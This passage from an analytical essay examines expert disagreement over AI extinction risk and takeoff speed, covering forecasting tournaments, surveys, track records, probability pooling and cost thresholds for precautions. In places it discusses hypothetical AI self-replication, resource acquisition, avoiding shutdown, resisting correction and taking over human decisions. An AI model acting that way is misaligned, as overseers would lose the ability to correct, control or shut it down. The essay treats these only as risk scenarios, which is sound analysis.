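The institute also found that forecasters who were more accurate in the near term were neither more nor less worried about the long run. The correlations between near-term accuracy and forecasts of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This record therefore gives little support to either superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk or experts' high ones.

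The absence of a correlation is weak evidence too. A score from 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which makes any real link harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from skill. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, which is easy to miss in a group of this size. The accuracy score also covers bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so someone could understand AI unusually well and still have a middling score.

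### Eighty hours of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the groups disagreed because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by having two small groups debate at length. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, which is the source of the 20% and 0.12% used above to compare ways of averaging.

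The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven concerned participants were domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

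Neither group changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

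The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would worry them more. Concerned participants said years of progress without such a finding would reassure them. Either answer should bring the two sides slightly closer. For the median pair, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

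Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether researchers would learn to give AI safe goals, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both. If that holds generally, the 2026 figures on automated research could change an outsider's view of takeoff speed while barely affecting the dispute about catastrophe.

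The groups were closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of a very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of their disagreement about catastrophe this century was about how soon this would happen. That differs slightly from the takeoff question, since an AI could far surpass people long before it had power over them.

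Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the difference to starting assumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Neither group is likely to abandon its starting point after two months of arguing about AI.

### Participants picked for disagreeing

The organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement. This means the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show how opinion is spread among researchers, and that the participants may have been unusually hard to persuade.

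To see how strong this effect could be, suppose half of the people who study AI risk are open to persuasion and half are stubborn. After years of debate, nine-tenths of the persuadable half have moved to the middle, while the stubborn half are still at the extremes. An organiser who recruits only from the extremes would get a group that is 91% stubborn. That group would barely move in eight weeks, even though 45% of the field had already moved to the middle after hearing the same arguments.

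The tournament partly addresses this concern, because its organisers didn't recruit people for their disagreements and its two groups still didn't persuade each other much. It had a broader sample than the later project, but its members may have lacked time to absorb the arguments. The later project's participants were well informed but had entrenched views. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, together they make it unlikely that the disagreement is just a misunderstanding that a few more hours of conversation would clear up. The arguments may still be useful to a newcomer, who has no position to defend.

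For each group in the project, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is sensible, but it means members of each camp would tend to change their minds together, so an outsider counting the experts on each side shouldn't treat their opinions as independent.

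### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

An outsider would have reason to trust one camp less if it hadn't heard the other's case. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, checked for this by surveying 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

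The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

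Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would be a good place to start. But people may read about AI safety because they are already worried, rather than become worried by reading about it. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried and nothing they read changes their minds. If 15 of those 20 read the safety literature and only 8 of the other 80 do, then 65% of readers will be worried compared with 6% of non-readers, which would make the arguments look highly persuasive even though they had no effect.

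The sample is also weak. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. At most about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their averages could easily have come out differently. The figures aren't always consistent. The abstract gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as 21%, but the detailed results imply that at least 37% knew a little about it.

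The eleven sceptics in the 2023 project had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case, but their median forecast was still 0.12%. Ignorance of the arguments can't explain their scepticism, though it may explain some in the wider profession. An outsider can learn more by asking a sceptic to explain instrumental convergence than by assuming he has never heard of it.

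### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

A particular researcher's record might be more useful than a group average. About fifteen years after the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, one reader went through its several hundred pages looking for predictions that events had since tested, and found five that seemed fairly clear:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
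| Will AI or software copies of brains come first? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Seldom | Usually | Hanson |
| Does AI progress depend on vast computing power? | No | To a large extent | Hanson |

The reader judged that Hanson had done a little better, and considered computing power one of the most important questions. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Since 2012, AI has advanced largely by using enormously more computing power.

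Others scored the same predictions differently. One commenter was surprised by the verdict on whether AI systems would share knowledge, because exchanging it between two language models seemed nearly impossible. Another gave that question to Yudkowsky, arguing that developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything. That change alone would turn Hanson's 3–2 lead into a 3–2 lead for Yudkowsky. The reader declined to name a winner on whether AI would need humanity's accumulated knowledge. The program AlphaGo Zero mastered the game of Go without studying human games, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

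The score is too close to give an outsider much reason to favour either man in general. The individual results are more useful as evidence about takeoff itself. If AI needs vast computing power and improvements spread easily between projects, it is harder for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world in hours, as Yudkowsky had thought possible. The whole industry could still speed up at once, so these results count against a sudden local takeoff more than against an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense.

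### How far to discount a bold forecaster

Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued more broadly against giving Yudkowsky's forecasts special weight. Many people in effective altruism gave them that weight because he had thought about the danger for longer than almost anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky's record on technological risk was at best fairly mixed and that he tended to make dramatic, overconfident claims. Until at least 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction. He also predicted that his own team would be able to build AGI before 2010. As another example, Garfinkel cited Yudkowsky's confidence that AI progress would come in sudden local jumps without much computing power.

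Several readers objected that Garfinkel had picked out Yudkowsky's failures. Garfinkel admits in the post that the sample is biased, and a commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the copy on LessWrong, asked why anyone would publish examples they knew to be cherry-picked. The objection is a strong one, because a critic who keeps looking could find three bad predictions whether the forecaster was right 30 times out of 40 or only twice, so the list alone has a Bayes factor of about 1. Garfinkel later explained that the examples were meant to be the beliefs that had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, which would make them stronger evidence, but conceded that the post hadn't supported its main conclusion well enough.

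Another defence was that original thinkers will make mistakes. People often have clean records because they never made a large claim, and Yudkowsky took the dangers of AI seriously long before most researchers did. Garfinkel answered that having an idea early doesn't make someone good at estimating its probability. The first scientist to take a strange theory seriously may be too attached to it to judge it well, and may have believed it before there was enough evidence.

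Both sides can be right, because an outsider can move toward a forecaster's view without adopting his confidence. Suppose a researcher with a history of overconfidence says a fast takeoff is 95% likely, and the outsider's prior is 20%. To reach 95%, she would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 76. If she thinks he counts every piece of evidence twice, she should use the square root, about 8.7, which raises her estimate to 69% instead. The size of the adjustment depends on how overconfident she thinks he is, and a handful of selected mistakes is a poor way to measure that.

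### From short questions to takeoff

All of these records concern questions that resolved within a few years or decades, and nobody has a record of forecasting takeoffs. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is limited evidence their skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. They find too few resolved forecasts to tell who is well calibrated. They also observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

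Our outsider can express her doubt as a probability. Let r be the chance that whatever made an expert better at the short questions also makes him better at judging takeoff. If it does, she weights him by his record. Otherwise she goes back to equal weights.

| Record in the expert's favour | r = 100% | r = 50% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 (the olympiad bet) | 67% | 58% | 52% |
| 65 to 1 (four AI results, treated as independent) | 98% | 74% | 55% |
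| Overwhelming | 100% | 75% | 55% |

When r is 10%, even a perfect record can't raise an expert's weight above 55%. Collecting more short-range forecasts would then be almost pointless, but finding questions closer to takeoff would help a lot. There is no good estimate of r, but I would put it nearer 10% than 100% for questions about test scores, because two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what happens once AI does most AI research. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about near-term AI while disagreeing about extinction.

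In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts roughly every month. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favor the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. Either result would only test forecasts about AGI's arrival.

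A forecasting question about takeoff speed would have to start from an intermediate milestone. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for the point when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Forecasters on both sides could say now how much faster they expect progress to be a year after that point than a year before it. Checking those forecasts would test their disagreement about takeoff much more directly than checking forecasts about a mathematics medal.

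## What opposed forecasts imply for action

Officials will have to decide on some precautions long before anyone can check whether a forecast of an intelligence explosion was right. They can often decide without knowing which expert is right, as long as they can judge whether the danger is probable enough to justify a particular precaution.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking if this is more than C, which means:

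p > C / L

If a precaution has a cost C of 1 and would prevent a loss L of 20, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C / L, or 5%. If it would prevent only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C / (e × L), which is 10% for a precaution that prevents half the loss.

Suppose a fast takeoff would cause a loss, and a precaution against that loss is worth taking if the loss is more than 5% likely. Researchers who put the probability of a fast takeoff at 90% and 10% should both want the precaution, so an outsider can support it without choosing between them. The two researchers disagree only about precautions with thresholds between 10% and 90%.

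The 2023 debate project's forecasts of existential catastrophe, 20% and 0.12%, fall on opposite sides of 5%, the probability at which the precaution breaks even. Arithmetic pooling gives 10.06%, for an expected loss of about 2, so the precaution is worth its cost of 1. Geometric pooling gives 1.7%, for an expected loss of 0.34, so the precaution isn't worth it. The policy therefore depends on the averaging method, which someone can choose without having any opinion about AI.

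People may also agree on the probability of a risk but disagree about when a risk warrants action. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that when colleagues dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Asking them how likely they think the risk is, and then how much they would spend to reduce it, would show which position they hold.

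### Accuracy scores and decisions

Geometric pooling has the better accuracy scores on past questions, which might favour doing without the precaution, but one critic in an online debate among forecasters argued that accuracy scores are the wrong test for choices like this. In the critic's example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Two experts give the event a 10% and a 0.1% chance. The arithmetic pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, while the geometric pool is about 1%, which makes it worth about 5. If the more doubtful expert says one in a billion instead, the arithmetic pool hardly changes, but the geometric pool falls so far that by that pool the certain 10 would be better even if the prize were 500,000. The critic thought this was crazy when one of the two experts still gave the event a 10% chance.

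A more accurate forecast can also lead to a worse decision about precautions. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 4% and would cause a loss of 50, while preventing it means a certain loss of 1. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability is above 2%. The geometric pool of 1.7% will get a better Brier score on average than the arithmetic pool of 10%, because it is closer to 4%. But someone who believes 1.7% will skip the precaution and lose 2 on average, while someone who believes 10% will take it and lose 1. The less accurate estimate leads to the better decision because it is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability.

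A defender of geometric pooling replied that a probability should be our best estimate, whatever we use it for. On this view, if caution gives us a reason to treat a risk as higher than the pool, we should raise the estimate for every purpose. This is right about an ideal estimate, since someone who knew the probability was 4% would have bought the precaution, but it doesn't show that the geometric pool is the best estimate. The defender also accepted arithmetic averaging for disputes about which expert's model is right, and the takeoff dispute seems to be mostly of that kind.

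The critic didn't think arithmetic pooling was always right either. If two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic pool of 5.05% implies that it will last about 20 years on average. But it would last an average of 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 if the second is, and the average of those is 505. The 20-year estimate is too low because it assumes the same 5% risk every year, although each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower risk. It is safer to work out a decision's result under each expert's view and then average the results. For a single decision about a precaution, this gives the same answer as arithmetic pooling.

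### How much weight an alarmist can claim

Under arithmetic pooling, a sceptic with half the weight can at most halve the other expert's estimate, even by saying zero. If the other expert says 20%, the combined estimate can't fall below 10%, which is still above the 5% threshold. Under geometric pooling, a low enough estimate from the sceptic can bring the combined estimate below any threshold above zero.

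In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen defends this feature by arguing that decisions depend on probabilities, not their logarithms. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, raising the first estimate to 3% matters far more to the decision than lowering the second to almost zero.

This floor on the pooled probability seems to let any alarmist dictate policy. If someone with weight w gives a probability of p, the pooled probability is at least w × p, so that person can force a precaution whenever w is above C / (L × p), where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. With the 5% threshold, an expert who says 20% needs a weight above 25%. But if the loss is a million times the cost, a crank who is certain of disaster needs a weight of just over one in a million.

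However, the weight is the listener's probability that a forecaster has the right model, and it should reflect how often such people are right. Suppose a thousand people each say that a different disaster is certain, and our outsider expects at most one of them to be correct. Their average weight is then at most 0.1%, far below the 5% threshold. She should also consider warnings about the precaution itself. If another crank warns that the precaution would cause the disaster, and she has no more reason to believe one crank than the other, the two warnings cancel.

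Even with these limits, preventing a very large loss may still seem worthwhile. A decision-maker can't pay for every such precaution, so she should compare the expected loss each one prevents per unit of cost. A commenter on Mennen's post suggested using a trimmed median, which discards extreme estimates, when we know that a few people are completely wrong. This would discard a crank's estimate, but also an extreme estimate from the only expert who had checked the facts.

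In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Both figures meet the 5% threshold, so the worry about AI doesn't depend on giving extra weight to the most worried researchers.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen rejected this way of debating the risk in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that most Americans have lived in an unusual period, when their country was dominant and technology did not change radically, and that AI is ending it. He compared AI to the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw these effects, yet he thought anyone who could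 rerun history would still choose to have the press.

Cowen concluded that the correct response to predictions of catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future. He also thought that arguing about the question at length makes people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society would hold together.

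He nevertheless wanted to go ahead with AI. The calm period was ending anyway, so he thought things could not stay as they were, and AI could at least bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. Waiting might let China shape the technology instead, and he saw no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. He tried three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument and rejected them all.

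One proposal was to start from a low base rate, since none of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity. Alexander answered that one could just as well count the roughly dozen times a more intelligent species descended from an earlier one and, by his account, wiped it out. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further than the first proposal, arguing that estimates should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. But no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives an event that hasn't occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. After a hundred inventions without an extinction, that is about 1%, which is enough to justify a precaution worth taking at a 0.5% risk but not one that requires a 5% risk.

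Another was to count scenarios, so that extinction gets 1% if it is one of a hundred possibilities. Alexander objected that the scenarios aren't equally likely or equally specific, and that anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. He also rejected the idea that a danger has zero probability until someone proves it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he recalled, doctors cited the lack of studies on whether the virus spread between people as a reason to say it didn't.

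Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and asked Cowen for his estimate. He said that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50% and needs a specific argument for any other number. But the number this rule gives depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a catastrophe in which transformative AI arrives, takes over decisions from humans, and either has bad goals from the start or later develops them and resists correction. If each of these four uncertain steps has a 50% chance, the risk is 19%, and they call this scenario "radically agnostic". If a catastrophe instead required six steps in a row, the same rule would put the risk at 1.6%.

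Alexander's summary is also somewhat unfair to Cowen, who didn't say that AI would be safe. Cowen expected great upheaval, and he supported and had funded work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argued for going ahead by comparing it with the alternatives. The starship example leaves out that comparison because nobody decides whether the ship comes. His point about pessimism has some merit. If people can invent a persuasive story of destruction about almost any technology, hearing one about AI is weak evidence that AI will be destructive.

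Cowen's agnosticism undermines his own prediction that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, since he said nobody could make such long-range forecasts. He and Balwit made more of them in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (2025), which foresees unprecedented flourishing and a crisis over what it means to be a person. One reader pointed out in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the* that engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing the long-term effects of nuclear power.

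Ruin can also be fairly likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely. Ten mutually exclusive routes to ruin, each with a 1% chance, add up to 10%. Cowen doesn't need to give an exact figure, but to oppose a precaution on grounds of probability, he does need to say that the total is below the level that would justify it.

### Great benefit against ruin

Suppose one expert predicts a great benefit from AI and another predicts ruin. If our outsider gives a benefit of size B a probability of b, and a ruin of size R a probability of r, together they contribute this much to the expected value of building AI:

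(b × B) − (r × R)

The two predictions offset each other only if the probability of the gain times its size equals the probability of the loss times its size. Equal probabilities aren't enough. For example, a 20% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40 give an expected value of −6.

Some actions are worth funding even when expected gains and losses cancel out. For example, a 60% chance of gaining 10 offsets a 20% chance of losing 30. Safety research that halved the chance of the loss without affecting the gain would raise the expected value from 0 to 3, so it would be worth funding at any cost below 3. A ban that halved both chances would leave the expected value at 0. The offset therefore matters for decisions that affect both outcomes, such as whether to build the technology.

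A larger benefit can strengthen the case for safety, because extinction would destroy the benefit too. Suppose the world is worth 1 without advanced AI. With advanced AI, it is worth V if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. If V is 1.5, building AI is worthwhile only when the risk is below 33%. If V is 10, it is worthwhile at any risk below 90%. But reducing the risk from 20% to 10% is worth 0.15 when V is 1.5 and 1 when V is 10, as much as the entire world without AI. An optimist who decides to build AI should therefore be willing to give up more for safety than someone who expects modest gains.

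Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion using a model of economic growth, in which they ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up transformative AI if the risk can't be eliminated. If the value of extra consumption has no upper limit, the benefits can outweigh extinction, but the planner would still pay a lot for safety. In the model, growth explodes only if AI takes over key decisions, and humans can never reverse the takeover. Someone who rejects those assumptions may see less need for the spending.

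Forecasts with similar risks of catastrophe can have very different chances of a good outcome. In two of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, the risk of catastrophe is 19% and 15%, but the chance of a safe growth explosion works out at about 6% and 65%, respectively. The gap between 6% and 65% matters much more to someone deciding whether to build AI than to someone deciding whether to make it safer.

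### What precaution costs

Precautions have downsides beyond the money governments spend on them. During a long delay, for example, people could die whom AI would have saved. In a discussion of *Wizards and prophets of AI*, one commenter said that any chance of AI killing everyone was enough reason to pause. Another asked whether a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, and a third commenter would probably accept a 1% risk if lowering it to 0.1% took fifty years.

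Reducing the risk by 0.9 percentage points would save an expected 72 million of the 8 billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, or 3 billion in fifty years at that rate. A fifty-year delay would therefore lose more lives than it saved if AI could have prevented more than 2.4% of those deaths. If the same reduction took two years, the threshold would be 60%. Counting future generations changes the answer again, because extinction would also prevent them from existing, and forecasters can't settle how much their lives should count.

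Delay could also increase the danger from other technologies. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* discusses the argument that the total risk depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and another technology has a 5% chance unless safe AI arrives first and removes that danger. Developing AI first carries a total risk of 10%. Developing it after the other technology carries a total risk of 14.5% if AI is no safer by then. Waiting reduces the total risk only if people use the time to bring AI's own risk below about 5.3%. A commenter there preferred too much caution to too little, because humanity would have a thousand years to correct the mistake, but that argument is good only if nothing else goes badly wrong in the meantime.

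Precautions can also concentrate power. Cowen (2023) complains in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain danger. A government that can stop companies from training AI systems might use the same power for other purposes. If a precaution causes 1 unit of harm and has a 10% chance of leading to abuses that cause 10 more, its expected harm is 2. If the loss it guards against is 20, the probability threshold for taking it rises from 5% to 10%, which the arithmetic pool of 10.06% barely exceeds. Doing nothing may concentrate power too, since Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to centralise decisions.

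False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. If officials correctly put a danger at 10%, a precaution against it will be unnecessary nine times out of ten. The decision may have been right each time, but the public will mostly see wasted money. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of making people ignore the next warning, and ignoring it causes an average loss of 1. This adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.45, to the cost of acting now, which raises the threshold from 5% to 7.25%. Officials can reduce this loss by publishing the probability beforehand, so that people know the danger will probably not occur.

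### Acts that suit both forecasts

Some precautions are cheap enough to suit experts who disagree enormously. This table uses invented costs, a loss of 20 and the forecasts of 20% and 0.12%:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold | Who should support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how fast AI research is speeding up | 0.002 | 10% | 0.1% | Both experts |
| Compulsory reports of dangerous incidents | 0.02 | 10% | 1% | The concerned expert and anyone using either pool |
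| A ready emergency plan | 0.1 | 25% | 2% | The concerned expert and anyone using the arithmetic pool |
| A long pause | 1.5 | 50% | 15% | The concerned expert only |

Measurement can also show which expert has the better model while there is still time to act. The two sides may also agree on safety research, since Cowen supports it despite rejecting the arguments of the people most worried about AI. But the precautions that everyone accepts may be much too weak if the concerned expert is right. In the table, measurement prevents 10% of the loss, and only if someone acts on the results.

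Governments could therefore agree in advance on what they will do if a measurement crosses a certain threshold. For example, they might commit to a pause if AI research starts to run at three times its earlier pace. A sceptic who gives this speedup a 10% chance expects the commitment to cause, on average, a tenth of the losses of an immediate pause. A researcher who gives it a 90% chance expects the pause to happen and may accept waiting for it.

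The researcher will want a low threshold for action, because a takeoff lasting months would leave little time to respond, while the sceptic will want one high enough that ordinary progress doesn't cross it. They can negotiate the threshold without first agreeing on whether an intelligence explosion is coming.
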